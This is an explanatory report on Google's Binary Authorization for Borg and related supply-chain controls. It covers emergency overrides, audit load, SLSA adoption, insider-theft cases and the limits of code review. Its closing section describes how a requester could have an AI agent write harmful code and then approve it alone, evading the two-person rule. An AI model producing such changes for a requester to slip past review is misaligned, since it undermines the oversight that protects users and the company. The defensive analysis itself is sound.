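### One override, step by step

Suppose that at 3 a.m. mail-search starts to crash whenever it meets a certain kind of attachment. The engineer on call finds a two-line fix, but no colleague is awake to review it, so Borg would normally refuse to start the repaired program. Google says its first priority in an outage is to restore the service, even if that means running code that nobody has reviewed or verifiably built. The override works like this:

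1. The engineer submits the job with an emergency response flag and a justification, such as "mail-search crashing on malformed attachments".
2. Borg starts the job even though it breaks the policy. The job gets the usual mail-search credentials, so it can read mailboxes.
3. BAB logs the details of the job, the justification and a reference to a snapshot of the code.
4. BAB notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the mail-search identity.

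The fix still needs a review in the morning. Until the team replaces the emergency version, the daily recheck should keep reporting it.

Without the snapshot, the emergency code may exist only on the engineer's laptop. But if the engineer built the program there, no provenance record proves that it came from the source code the engineer supplied. Google doesn't say whether the snapshot includes the finished program, which investigators could at least reverse-engineer.

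Configuration changes can be just as urgent. Spradlin and colleagues give the example of an engineer who has to divert traffic from a failing system and can't wait for the regular release process.

The same flag also lets a job run when BAB itself fails. In that case, the code may be fully reviewed but BAB can't verify it. The later audit is easier because BAB can check the job as usual once it is back, and people need to look only at jobs that fail the check. Google doesn't explain how the log entry and the two notices get written while BAB, which normally writes them, is down.

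### What one person can still do

A thief can also use the override by typing a justification. Spradlin and colleagues list the override as a known way around the check, and they rely on logging and auditing to limit the danger. Google's description of BAB doesn't mention a second approver, so it seems that one person who may launch jobs as mail-search can still run any program under that identity, though doing so sets off an alarm. The alarm goes out at launch and reaches people outside the thief's own team, but it may still come too late to stop a quick theft.

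Google is stricter with what it calls foundational services, such as identity management, whose failure could affect all its products. Where it applies the highest levels of BAB and of its administrative controls, Google says nobody has unilateral access to these services, even in an emergency. The one exception is when staff have locked themselves out. The SSH keys for these lockouts stay offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and Google logs a full transcript of any session that uses them.

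Asking a second person to approve an override takes much less time than a code review. *Design for Least Privilege*, another chapter of Google's 2020 book, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, points out that this approval also works when the code repository or the review system is down. But an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager, or a senior colleague standing at the desk, so the chapter suggests letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards.

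Barrett and colleagues would generally restrict emergency overrides to site reliability engineers. They also want the teams that run production services to test the override regularly, because those teams might otherwise discover during an outage that it doesn't work. For the system that controls network access, they allow overrides only from "panic rooms", which have extra physical security.

### Why two teams get the notice

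Teams at Google usually review their own overrides, for example by going through the past week's at a regular meeting. Barrett and colleagues argue that peers can spot even well-disguised misuse because they know the work. A teammate would notice if someone kept using the override to reach a resource they didn't need.

A central team knows less about each service than the team that runs it, but can see events across all of them. An attacker who takes over one team's account and uses it to reach a second team may cause only one or two odd events in each, and neither team would connect them. The central team is also the safeguard if the attacker belongs to the team that owns the account. According to Google's 2025 description of privileged access, security staff separate from the engineering teams first determine whether a violation was deliberate, accidental or caused by a fault. If they suspect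 malice, they escalate the case and collect more logs.

Both groups depend on the justification. Google often asks for a structured one, such as a bug or ticket number, because a program can check it. If a support worker opens a customer's payment details and cites a case number, the program can confirm that the case belongs to that customer. A similar check on the 3 a.m. override could confirm that somebody had reported a mail-search outage before the engineer used the flag. The BAB document requires a justification but doesn't specify its form.

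### Why overrides have to be rare

Spradlin and colleagues say that every override must raise an alarm and get a quick audit. This is practical only if overrides are rare, because auditors may otherwise be unable to tell an attack from ordinary use.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a company starts 100,000 jobs a day and each audit takes 15 minutes. If engineers override the check for 0.01% of launches, the security team gets 10 alerts a day, which one person can audit in two and a half hours. At 1%, the team gets 1,000 alerts a day and needs about 31 people working full days. A team that could still audit only 10 would leave 99% of the alerts unread and would probably miss an important one.

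The acceptable rate therefore depends on the number of launches. Lees and Chuvakin report 4 billion containers a week, or about 570 million a day, and 0.01% of that is 57,000. The number of launch decisions must be smaller, because one job can start many containers. Even so, Google probably needs a rate far below 0.01%.

A BAB failure would also cause many overrides at once. In the hypothetical company, a one-hour failure would hold up about 4,200 launches. If a tenth of them couldn't wait, engineers would use the override about 420 times in that hour, as often as they normally would in six weeks at the lower rate. An attacker could try to hide among these overrides. Automatically rechecking the jobs afterwards would clear most of the legitimate ones.

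In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined access logs from a hospital's electronic patient records and found that staff used the mechanism for exceptional access so often and so widely that it was no longer exceptional. The log was huge and many of the stated reasons were uninformative or chosen from a preset list, so nobody could feasibly audit it for misuse. Clinical work is probably less predictable than running software, so the hospital's experience is weak evidence of how often engineers would use an override. It does show that requiring a reason and keeping a complete log aren't enough if people use the exception every day.

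The informative reasons in the hospital's log also suggested how the system could meet those needs without exceptions. Barrett and colleagues likewise treat an override as a sign that the normal tools may lack something. If the mail-search team overrides BAB every week to change the same setting, a faster way to make that change with review would make those overrides unnecessary.

### Standing exceptions

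The table covers four cases in which Google accepts less than its usual review without an emergency.

| Exception | Who decides | What record remains | What protection is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive policy for a service without sensitive data | The service's owners and whoever reviews the policy change | The policy's history, and the source code if the policy still requires auditable code | Review of the code or, with BAB off, every BAB check at launch |
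| Permissive policy for a sensitive service | An approver whom Google does not name | The same, and presumably the approval | The same, under an identity that can reach sensitive data |
| Opt-out from blocking | Google does not say who judges the justification | The justification, and any violations that later checks find | Prevention, though not detection |
| Third-party code | The package's owners at Google, with central reviewers for the first import | The code's origin, version and owners | Often, a second person's review of each change made outside Google |

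A permissive policy for a service without sensitive data is safe only while the service has no access to such data. Suppose a test tool runs with BAB off and another team later lets the tool's identity read mailboxes. The tool's owners should have to tighten its policy first, but Google doesn't describe what happens if they forget. Google does track how well its systems conform to BAB and publishes the results internally, so the team that holds the mailboxes could look up the tool before granting access.

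A sensitive service that needs an exception can opt out of blocking and still get alerts, or it can enforce a policy that requires only auditable code, which still guarantees a copy of the source code.

Standing exceptions can also remain in place after the reason for them is gone. An override ends when the job it started ends, and Google's temporary grants of administrative access typically last less than a day, but Google doesn't say whether BAB exceptions expire. If they don't, a team that got one to finish a difficult migration could still have it years later.

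Google also names some work that doesn't suit human review before deployment, notably iterative machine learning development, and says it uses other controls there.

### Code from outside the company

Suppose the mail-search program reads attachments with an open-source library, and the library's developers make 400 changes between two versions. A Google engineer imports the new version as a single change, and a reviewer approves it after confirming that it is the right version. Perhaps no one at Google has read the 400 changes. The code has now been submitted to the official repository, so a program that contains it meets the strictest BAB policy without a flag or an opt-out, and BAB has no violation to report.

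Google's published rules for third-party code focus on the first import, which needs approval from a central group of reviewers, at least one other owner of the package and, for some programming languages, a language specialist. The central group mainly reviews licences. Later changes don't need its approval, though Google's ordinary code review still applies to most of its repository. The security team tracks new packages automatically, but its review usually doesn't delay a launch, so a product may be in use before that review is finished.

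Google's *Document the Code and its Context* requires each third-party package to name at least two full-time employees as owners, directly or through another package's list. It also requires a file giving the code's origin, version, last upgrade date and security information. Under Google's *//third_party Owners' and Users' Responsibilities*, owners must watch for reported vulnerabilities and fix them promptly. An owner who wants to step down and can't find a replacement must delete the package. If a package breaks the rules, Google expects a fix or an approved exception within two months.

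These duties work best against flaws that somebody has already reported, and much less well against a backdoor that an outside developer has hidden in a routine update. Google advises other organisations to start by keeping a repository of all the third-party code they use and to vet it regularly.

### The override in Google's public product

Customers of Google's cloud product also get an override. When Guo announced the product in 2018, an engineer used the override by adding an annotation, a short piece of text, to the launch request, and the annotation appeared in the audit log. Google's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* now recommends a label instead, although the annotation still works. The product logs every use of the override, even if the image would have passed the policy. Customers can search the logs for overrides separately from blocked launches, trial runs and launches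 that went ahead because the check was unavailable.

The rest is largely up to the customer, who must review the log or set up alerts. Google asks for a justification on Cloud Run, another of its container services, but not in its instructions for Kubernetes. A paid monitoring service can also send alerts. Google's *Defense Evasion*, a September 2025 guide to a feature then in preview, treats an override as a possible attack and tells investigators to check what else the same account did. None of these instructions mention a snapshot of the source code or an automatic notice to the team that owns the program, both of which BAB provides inside Google.

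The product offers a central allowlist for third-party images that lack the customer's own signatures. Guo presents the list as a way to find outdated images quickly, but an image on it runs without proof that it went through the customer's build process.

### What Google has not published

Google has not published how often its engineers override BAB, how soon overrides are audited or whether any turned out to be an attack. It also hasn't said how many services have permissive policies or opt out, and says only that exceptions for sensitive services are rare. In June 2024 it said that "the majority" of its production workloads run programs and configurations built verifiably from reviewed code, which could mean anything from just over half to nearly all. This is compatible with its 2021 statement that BAB was mandatory for all production workloads, because a service with a permissive policy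 still has a policy. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much unreviewed code runs at Google, or whether overrides are rare enough for audits to catch an attacker.

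## How did Google bring thousands of teams under the rule, and is there evidence that it works?

Google's engineers already followed most of the practices that BAB enforces, and they worked on shared systems that a few central teams could change. That made the rollout much easier than it would be at most companies. Google says that adoption was broad and imposed little burden, but it has published almost no measurements.

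### What Google already had

Google says adoption was easier because most teams used the same source control, review process, build system and deployment system. Its services also had their own identities, so Google could write a separate policy for each one. Google suggests that a company whose services don't yet have identities find another way to protect its identity tokens in the meantime.

Google could bring thousands of teams under the rule probably mainly because it had a single build service and a single cluster manager. Once the build service signed provenance records by default, every team that used it had them, and no engineer had to do anything differently. One check in Borg Prime covered every job on Borg. A company whose 200 teams each ran their own build server would have to add signing 200 times and protect 200 signing keys. In *Software Supply Chain Integrity*, a statement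 to the US standards institute NIST, Google recommends relying on a small number of source, build and packaging platforms because such platforms are hard to build correctly.

It also mattered that Google's engineers already reviewed each other's code, because a central team can add a signing step for everyone but can't create that habit. BAB could therefore make review a condition of launch without much visible change. At a company without the habit, the same rule would either stop work or teach people to approve changes unread, which Spradlin and colleagues call rubber-stamping. Google advises such companies to introduce formal reviews before enforcing them at deployment.

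Google's single repository was convenient but less essential, since a policy can name any approved repository. At first, BAB supported only Borg jobs that came through Google's usual source control, build and packaging systems, but Google later added support for alternatives to all three. Uniform tools made it easier to start, but BAB can evidently work without them.

### A ladder of small steps

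Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the rollout as a ladder rather than an all-or-nothing "moonshot". A team could join at whatever level it had already reached and work towards the next.

Under the levels Chen describes, the mail-search team could move from level 0 to level 3 one step at a time, and each step would be useful even if the team went no further.

Spradlin and colleagues argue for going slowly because a bug in one of these controls can hold up engineers across the company and, at worst, cause an outage. If a company introduced a new build system, provenance checks and configuration review in one weekend, and launches began to fail on Monday, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible.

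Google also tried to spare product teams the work. Besides signing builds by default, it automated the policies that govern admission to Borg. It chose a limited policy language so that when BAB refused a launch, the error message could explain how to fix the problem. If a program came from the wrong source, for example, the engineer could rebuild it from the approved source or ask to change the policy. If the message said only "does not meet policy", engineers wouldn't know what to do next, and thousands of teams would soon generate many requests for help.

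### Volunteers first, then a mandate

Before making anything mandatory, Google asked for volunteers among a few service owners who would benefit immediately from enforcement and give feedback on it. It then set up a formal team to track the changes and identified an accountable owner in each product team to carry them out. Google says that finding people to drive the change in each product group was the biggest factor in its success.

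Shared infrastructure handled most of the work of bringing teams under the rule, but some tasks still needed people who knew the individual services. A central team can produce provenance for everyone and still not know which folder mail-search should come from, or that somebody on the mail-search team runs a weekly repair script from a laptop. Someone close to the service has to find that script, move it into the repository and persuade colleagues to stop using the old copy. The owners made sure that somebody did these remaining tasks.

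The volunteers' experience is weak evidence of how hard the rule was for other teams to adopt, because Google picked people who expected to benefit. A team with dozens of old scripts would have had a harder time.

Some teams also adopted BAB for compliance, because it automated many of the Sarbanes-Oxley checks on financial reporting systems. If an auditor asks whether anyone could have changed a revenue program alone, staff without BAB might pick 50 releases and look up the approval for each. With BAB, they can show that the policy required review all year and then examine the exceptions, which covers every launch instead of a sample. Google recommends encoding a few basic requirements first and adding more later.

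An automated compliance check saves work even if nobody ever attacks the system, so it is easier to justify to a product team than protection against malicious insiders, who are rare and whose absence nobody can observe.

### Why new projects now start with blocking

Lees and Chuvakin report that Google first introduced its policies in a trial mode that recorded violations without blocking anything. This avoided disruption and revealed existing problems such as outdated software. But the operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. Google now typically enforces the policies on new projects after only a brief trial to check that the rules are correct.

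Blocking policy violations in new services helps a company clear its backlog of existing violations sooner. For example, a hypothetical company has 200 services that break its policy, and its staff can fix 10 a month. Its teams also launch 5 new services a month that break the policy. If the company only records violations, the backlog shrinks by 5 a month and takes 40 months to clear. If it blocks violations in new services, the backlog shrinks by 10 a month and takes 20 months. Blocking a new service is also less risky than blocking an existing one, because nobody depends on the new one yet.

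For this to work, a policy has to apply to projects that don't exist yet. Lees and Chuvakin suggest writing each policy for a whole part of the organisation rather than for a list of systems. They also found it hard to enforce rules across teams that use different tools, and favour a central platform team that provides standard tools and templates. Individual teams can still add their own checks.

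It isn't always clear whose experience the article describes. It uses the name of Google's cloud product for the internal system as well, and presents its lessons as coming from both Google and its customers. It also draws on a May 2022 podcast episode with Sandra Guo, a product manager at Google Cloud (Cloud Security Podcast by Google, 2022). "We" may therefore sometimes mean the people who run Borg and sometimes the people who advise customers, and some of the lessons may be several years old.

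The article still recommends that newcomers begin in trial mode. This is reasonable for a company with many existing services, because blocking them all at once could stop work. The article therefore supports treating old and new projects differently more than it supports skipping the trial.

### A similar check at Block

Block's *Kube-Policies BinauthZ* describes a similar check that the payments company built for Kubernetes. Kubernetes can restrict where container images come from, but it doesn't by itself check who signed them or how they were built.

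Block's build systems sign each image. When Kubernetes receives a request to start a pod, which is a group of containers that run together, Block's admission check goes through these steps:

1. It lists the images in the pod.
2. It uses each image's address to look up which key should have signed it.
3. It fetches the signature from Amazon's image registry and verifies it with Amazon's key management service.
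4. It reads the signed facts about the build, such as the repository, branch and build system, and compares them with the rules.

A rule can require an approved build system, for example, or a branch on which every change needs two approvals.

Block's check has 10 seconds to verify all the images in a request. If it fails or runs out of time, Kubernetes refuses to start the pod, except in some system areas of the cluster where the check can fail open. Google's 100-millisecond target for BAB was a goal for normal operation, while Block's 10 seconds is the maximum allowed.

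Speed is a problem for Block because each verification calls two outside services, and one release can start many pods within seconds. Without caching, the checks could exceed the services' rate limits and stop legitimate launches. Block therefore verifies images in parallel and stores the results for an hour. It stores definite failures, such as a wrong signature, but not temporary ones, such as a network timeout. If it stored temporary failures too, a one-second fault could keep a good image out for an hour. Caching is also risky if an image's name doesn't include its hash, because someone could point the name at a different image during that hour.

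Block has several build systems, each with its own key, so a company evidently doesn't need a single build service to enforce a rule like this. But Block already had a common cluster platform and an admission check that it ran and trusted. It had a similar motive too, since it must comply with Sarbanes-Oxley and the payment card industry's security standard. Extending its own check also avoided a vendor's per-machine fee.

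Block's approach is similar to BAB's, but Block chooses the key based on the image's address, whereas BAB chooses the policy based on the identity the job will use. If two correctly signed programs come from the same registry, Block's signature check alone doesn't determine which of them may read payment records.

Block runs automated tests on every proposed change to the system. The tests confirm that the cluster admits a correctly signed image and refuses one with the wrong key, the wrong build system or no signature. They are useful for checking that the system works as designed, but Block doesn't report how many real launches it has refused, how many of those refusals were mistakes or how much time the check adds.

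### What happened to SLSA

SLSA, the open standard that grew out of BAB, is a wider test of whether the approach works outside Google. The version Google proposed in June 2021 had four levels, ranging from a scripted build that produced provenance at the lowest to two-person review of every change at the highest. Google acknowledged that most projects might find the highest level difficult.

Version 1.0 of SLSA, released in April 2023, dropped the original's rules for source code and covered only builds. For two and a half years, a company could reach the top level of the standard without anyone reviewing its code, even though review is central to BAB. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, restored rules for source code in a separate Source Track, and the highest of its four levels again requires two-party review. The SLSA project is still developing tracks for build environments and dependencies.

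Some companies have found the levels useful. In a December 2025 post on the SLSA blog, Brett Smith, a developer at the software company SAS, describes using them to turn vague US government security requirements into specific tasks. SAS aimed for the highest build level for most releases and treated two-party review as its "gold standard" for production code. Smith says the levels let the company show progress and justify further investment, much as Google's ladder did. He gives no figures on cost or attacks.

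Tamanna, Fahl and colleagues (2024) studied the difficulties more systematically in *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework for Software Supply Chain*. They collected 1,523 discussions of SLSA from the issue trackers of 233 GitHub repositories between June 2021 and September 2023. They used topic-modelling software to sort the discussions by the words they contained, then combined the resulting topics into nine groups. Two of the researchers then read 179 discussions closely, about 20 from each group.

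| Difficulty | Discussions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complex implementation | 901 | Tools fail without a clear message |
| Unclear communication | 357 | Nobody has defined terms such as "hermetic build" clearly |
| Limited feasibility | 219 | A project has no second person to review changes |
| Unclear relevance | 46 | Developers can't tell which attacks SLSA prevents |

The counts are approximate, because they depend on how the software sorted the discussions, and the researchers read only about an eighth of them. People also tend to open an issue when something goes wrong, so the study can show which problems occur but not how often adoption succeeds. Projects that looked at SLSA and gave up immediately would mostly be missing from the data.

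Developers' main difficulties were generating provenance, keeping the tools working and finding out why a check had failed. Google's central teams could solve these once for everybody. Google had also had trouble finding out why checks failed, when uploads of provenance failed silently and BAB refused legitimate programs.

Two-party review can be hard to adopt, even though only 19 of the discussions were about it. Many open-source projects have a single maintainer, who can't satisfy the requirement however good the tools are. The researchers also found disagreement over whether pair programming or automated review should count as two-party review.

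Signed build records are still rare in open-source software. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, examined four large public registries from which developers download code packages. Only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages had a signed build record, depending on the registry. The researchers also tried to rebuild packages from source. Of the rebuilds that finished, 53% to 87% matched the published package, even after the researchers allowed for harmless differences. The biggest obstacle was identifying which version of the source code a package came from. Google's build service records this automatically, but these registries accept packages that developers have built in many different ways.

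Even where signatures exist, the software that installs packages often doesn't check them. *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026) tested whether 25 popular installation tools would detect malicious code inserted by a compromised registry. Only two verified the integrity of every package they downloaded. Signing by default was therefore only part of what Google achieved, because BAB also made Borg check the records before starting a job.

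### How strong is the evidence?

The strongest evidence for BAB is that Google still uses it. A rule that regularly stopped engineers from releasing software would be hard to keep for more than a decade at a company that launches billions of containers a week. This suggests that Google can tolerate the burden for ordinary production services. It is weaker evidence that BAB improves security, because a company might also keep an ineffective control for compliance or out of habit.

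The design also gives good reason to think the rule works. If every route to a sensitive identity goes through Borg Prime, and BAB requires provenance, then a program from an engineer's laptop can't get that identity without an exception. This argument doesn't rely on statistics, but it assumes Google has closed the other routes, which outsiders can't check.

Google itself makes stronger claims. It wrote in 2019 that BAB had allowed it to reduce insider risk and prevent possible attacks, and in 2021 it called the model "proven to work at scale". Chaudhuri and colleagues report that BAB lets thousands of teams comply with software development standards "with minimal overhead". None of these statements includes the number of attacks stopped, the share of jobs at each policy level, or a controlled measurement of overhead.

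The claim about overhead also covers only the effort of complying with standards, compared with an earlier process that was partly manual. It doesn't obviously include the time engineers spend on reviews or the cost of building and defending the central systems. Google would have spent much of that time and money anyway, but another company might have to start from nothing.

The Google documents also don't independently confirm one another. Mark Lodato, a Google engineer, co-wrote the 2020 book chapter and the 2024 paper, and was the named speaker for the statement to NIST. He and the other authors know the system well, but they are describing their own company's work, and the 2025 article promotes a product that Google sells.

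The nearest thing to a measurement of the disruption comes from a different kind of rule. pnpm, a tool that installs JavaScript packages, has an optional setting that blocks a release if the evidence of its origin is weaker than for an earlier release of the same package. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tried to install the latest versions of 1,000 popular packages and 997 recently updated ones with the setting on. The setting blocked 1.6% of the popular packages and 7.6% of the recently updated ones. One legitimate security fix, which its maintainers had published by hand, caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages.

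The benefits were limited. Only 17.5% of the attacked packages in a census of malicious releases had earlier evidence that the rule could use for comparison. When Santos-Grueiro replayed documented attacks, the rule flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of them through by adding the missing evidence. Waiting a day before installing any new release would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases in the replay.

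BAB should do better on both counts. It compares a program with an explicit policy rather than with past releases, and an engineer at Google can add a valid provenance record only through the official build service. A valid record still doesn't make code safe. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports that a compromised JavaScript package had valid provenance. The pnpm figures can't be used to estimate BAB's error rate, but they show that checking origin can block legitimate work, including urgent security fixes, and that researchers can measure how often this happens.

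Google was in a good position to make such measurements. Teams came under the rule at different times, so it could have compared how quickly they released software before and after they joined, using teams that hadn't joined yet as a control. To test security, it could ask staff to try to run unapproved programs under sensitive identities and count how many attempts succeed. Outsiders would learn less from a count of refused launches, because most refusals are probably mistakes, and a thief who knows about BAB may never submit an unapproved program. Google has published no results of these kinds.

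## What can still go wrong when all running code has been reviewed?

BAB's strictest policy ensures that somebody other than the author approved a program and its settings, but not that the approver was honest or careful. Suppose the engineer who wants to copy a user's mail gives up on laptop builds and overrides and sends the copying code for review as part of mail-search. If a colleague approves it, the official service will build it, every record will be genuine, and Borg will start the program with access to mailboxes.

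Spradlin and colleagues at Google claim only that review makes an attack harder and more likely to be detected, because the attacker has to write a harmful change that a colleague will accept. They recommend combining review with automated tests and other defences. How much harder review makes an attack, and how useful the evidence is afterwards, vary a good deal with how review fails.

### Two dishonest people, or two stolen accounts

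Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the system's aim as limiting what employees can do "while acting alone". Two engineers who cooperate fall outside that aim, since one can write a harmful change and the other can approve it. An outsider who controls both accounts can do the same without either engineer knowing. Spradlin and colleagues list both cases as limitations of code review, and SLSA lists collusion among the threats it doesn't currently address.

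Requiring a second person still helps because dishonest employees are rare. At the hypothetical rate of one in 10,000, the chance that a malicious engineer on a team of ten has a willing accomplice among the other nine is about 0.09%. The engineer would usually have to recruit someone, and anyone they approached might report them.

Stealing a second account can be much easier for an outsider than recruiting a second accomplice is for an insider, because a fake login page that fools one engineer may well fool another on the same team. The evidence is also worse, because the change will be recorded under the names of two innocent people.

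SLSA suggests that organisations worried about collusion require more reviewers, or more senior ones, but warns of diminishing returns. A third reviewer delays all changes to stop the very few that are dishonest.

### Approval without understanding

An attacker doesn't need an accomplice if the reviewer approves the change without reading it. Spradlin and colleagues say that reviewers must understand the details of a change and what it means for the system, or ask the author to explain. BAB can't check whether they did, since an approval leaves the same record whether the reviewer read the change carefully or only scrolled through it. SLSA doesn't address blind approval either.

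SLSA addresses some related problems. At its highest source level, an approval lapses if the author changes the code afterwards, and the review system has to show changes in a form reviewers can judge. If a change replaces an image, for example, the reviewer should see the picture rather than raw data. SLSA also suggests that organisations name experts for each part of the code and require their approval, which resembles Google's rule that the owners of a system must agree to changes.

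A careful reviewer can still miss a harmful change that looks harmless. Such a change, which SLSA calls a "bugdoor", may look like an ordinary programming mistake. Google acknowledges in its guidance on writing code that even security experts can write insecure code, because it is hard to keep every consideration in mind at once. Reviewers who miss mistakes in their own code will also miss some flaws that a colleague has disguised.

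Review probably does best against crude attacks. SLSA cites the cryptocurrency project SushiSwap, where a contractor with repository access added code that redirected funds to themself. A reviewer could have caught the change. A well-made bugdoor, which is a backdoor disguised as an accidental bug, takes more skill and time, and its author can't be sure it will survive both review and testing.

The evidence is weaker against a bugdoor than against an obvious theft. The repository identifies the author, but the author can say it was a mistake, and investigators may be unable to prove otherwise. They can still check the author's other changes for similar mistakes.

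### Reviewed programs that follow unreviewed instructions

A program's behavior also depends on the data it reads while running. Suppose mail-search opens a shared file that lists where to send copies of its index. Anyone who can edit that file can redirect the copies without changing the code or the launch settings. BAB checks the flags and arguments that come with a job, but it doesn't control files that the program opens after launch.

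A program built to run other people's scripts is a more extreme case. Its reviewers approved its ability to run scripts, but they never saw the scripts that people later give it. If the program runs under an identity that can read mailboxes, then in effect every script it runs can read them too.

Spradlin and colleagues recommend treating as much of this material as possible like code. In their example, only the deployment process can change the list of people who may open a cloud storage folder, so nobody can edit the list by hand. The mail-search team could protect its shared file the same way. But the chapter concedes that not all configuration can be treated as code, and some inputs change by the minute or come from users. In those cases, the team has to limit the damage, for instance by running scripts under an identity that can't read mail.

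Such incidents are also harder to investigate. The provenance record leads investigators to the reviewed program, which looks harmless. Unless somebody kept a copy of the file or script the program used, as it was at the time, they may never learn what the program did.

### The systems that everyone has to trust

BAB's decisions can be trusted only if the repository, the build service and Borg Prime can be trusted. Attackers once broke into the server that held the source code of PHP, a programming language for websites, and inserted two malicious changes. If this happened at a company with a check like BAB, the build service would fetch the altered code and sign an accurate record of where it came from, and the program would pass although no reviewer had seen the changes.

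Administrators are a risk too, since some may be able to suspend the review rule. SLSA recommends requiring two people to approve changes to the systems that enforce the rule and logging what administrators do. It doesn't yet address attacks that exploit a flaw in the repository's own software. Spradlin and colleagues call locking down the automated systems the most challenging step. They suggest going through every way an administrator could make a change without review and finding how to close each one.

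A company with a single build service can concentrate on protecting it, whereas an attacker facing many build servers can choose the weakest. But a successful attack on the single service would affect every program the company builds.

After an incident, investigators can check the build service by repeating a reproducible build elsewhere. If the service had secretly added something, the results would differ. Repeating the build would not reveal a malicious change in the repository, because both builds would include it.

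### Secrets that leave without a job

An employee can also take secrets without running a program on the cluster, as the case of Linwei Ding shows. Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains AI models. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) says that his job entitled him to read confidential documents about the data centres' chips and software. Starting in May 2022, he copied information from these documents and uploaded over 1,000 files of it to a personal account in about a year.

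Nothing in this account involves a job on Borg, so BAB had nothing to check. Google's other controls restricted the documents to employees whose work required them, logged file transfers and monitored some of the data leaving its network. Prosecutors had a reason to list these measures, because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. Ding copied the material in a way that helped him avoid immediate detection.

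Google noticed a further upload in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he had uploaded the files only as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. Later that month Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. More than 19 months after the first upload, it searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which the logs had recorded but nobody had recognised as theft.

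A colleague also helped Ding, perhaps without knowing about the theft. On three days in December, while Ding was in China, the colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office, which made it look as if Ding were at work. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this. Controls that depend on a second person have to allow for such favours, since an engineer might ask for a quick approval in much the same way.

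In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He stole more than 2,000 pages, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft Of Confidential AI Technology*. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit China's government, but upheld the trade-secret convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In September Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

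In October the government was appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet Google, which has unusually strong security, didn't notice it for a year and a half. A single case can't show how often this happens, and a more skilful thief might never appear in court records.

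*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from the research institute RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), explains why such information is hard to protect. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. Model weights are files that a company can keep in a few places and guard, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories. A short conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to pass one on.

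Model weights are also much larger than written insights. The weights of a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes. Two thousand pages of plain text take up about 6 megabytes, so they are far easier to miss in a company's ordinary traffic. A check on jobs can therefore do much more to protect weights than to protect insights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal insights. Above all, they recommend compartmentalisation, which means limiting how much of the whole any one person can see. They set out five levels of protection, the first two of which mostly extend ordinary company practice. The top two could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on travel and remote work, and would restrict how researchers normally share ideas.

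### Who is the second person when an AI writes the code?

The two-person rule assumes that a person wrote the code. When an AI agent writes it, a company has to decide who counts as the author and who else must agree to the change.

Agents can also make careless approval more likely if they produce code faster than people can read it. Suppose an engineer spends an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code, and the team then adopts agents that write ten times as much. Reading it all at the same pace would take ten hours a day. Unless most of the new code were routine and quick to check, the engineer would have to skim, leave some of the reading to software or let changes wait.

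Two approved changes that are harmless separately could do harm together. SLSA notes that if a team adds 60 changes an hour, the main version of the code goes unchanged for only about a minute at a time. Large organisations therefore collect approved changes and add them as a batch, so nobody reviews the combined result in advance.

The highest level of SLSA's *Source*, the part of the standard on source code, requires at least two "trusted persons" to agree to each change. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised. They can be the person who submits the change and one reviewer, or two reviewers. An AI agent that writes code can't be either of them, even if it has its own account.

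| How the change is made | People who agree to it | Meets SLSA's two-person rule? |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer submits an agent's code, and a colleague approves it | Two | Yes |
| An agent submits its own code, and one engineer approves it | One | No, a second human reviewer must agree |
| An engineer asks an agent for a change and then approves it | One | No |
| An agent writes the code, and another AI approves it | None | No, unless the organisation makes an exception |

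Having an AI write the code and a human review it is the arrangement closest to the original rule. If one engineer submits the agent's code and another reviews it, two people have taken responsibility, and the reviewer may catch harmful code whether it came from the engineer's request or from a fault in the agent. But the engineer may have read only the agent's summary, and so may not know what is in the change as they would if they had written it by hand. If the reviewer also skims the code, it will be recorded as approved by two people even though neither has read it carefully.

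When an engineer approves code that an agent wrote at their request, no second person has reviewed it. The review system records two accounts, but one human controls both. SLSA describes the same weakness in older automation, where someone who controls a bot and also has a personal account can approve their own changes. It suggests barring bots from writing or reviewing code, or requiring more human reviews when a bot is involved.

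Google requires approval from "at least one engineer other than the author". If a company adopted that wording and counted an AI agent as the author, the engineer who instructed the agent could approve its code. The mail thief would only need to ask an agent to write the copying code, then approve it. A company can close this gap by treating whoever made the request as an author.

The TODO Group (2026), an association for people who manage open-source work at companies, describes OpenFab, an experimental system that turns written requests into code. OpenFab checks the code, signs a record of how it was produced, and can require a set number of people to approve each change, so that nobody can merge their own. If the record also names the person who made the request, investigators can trace the code to that person as well as to the agent that wrote it.

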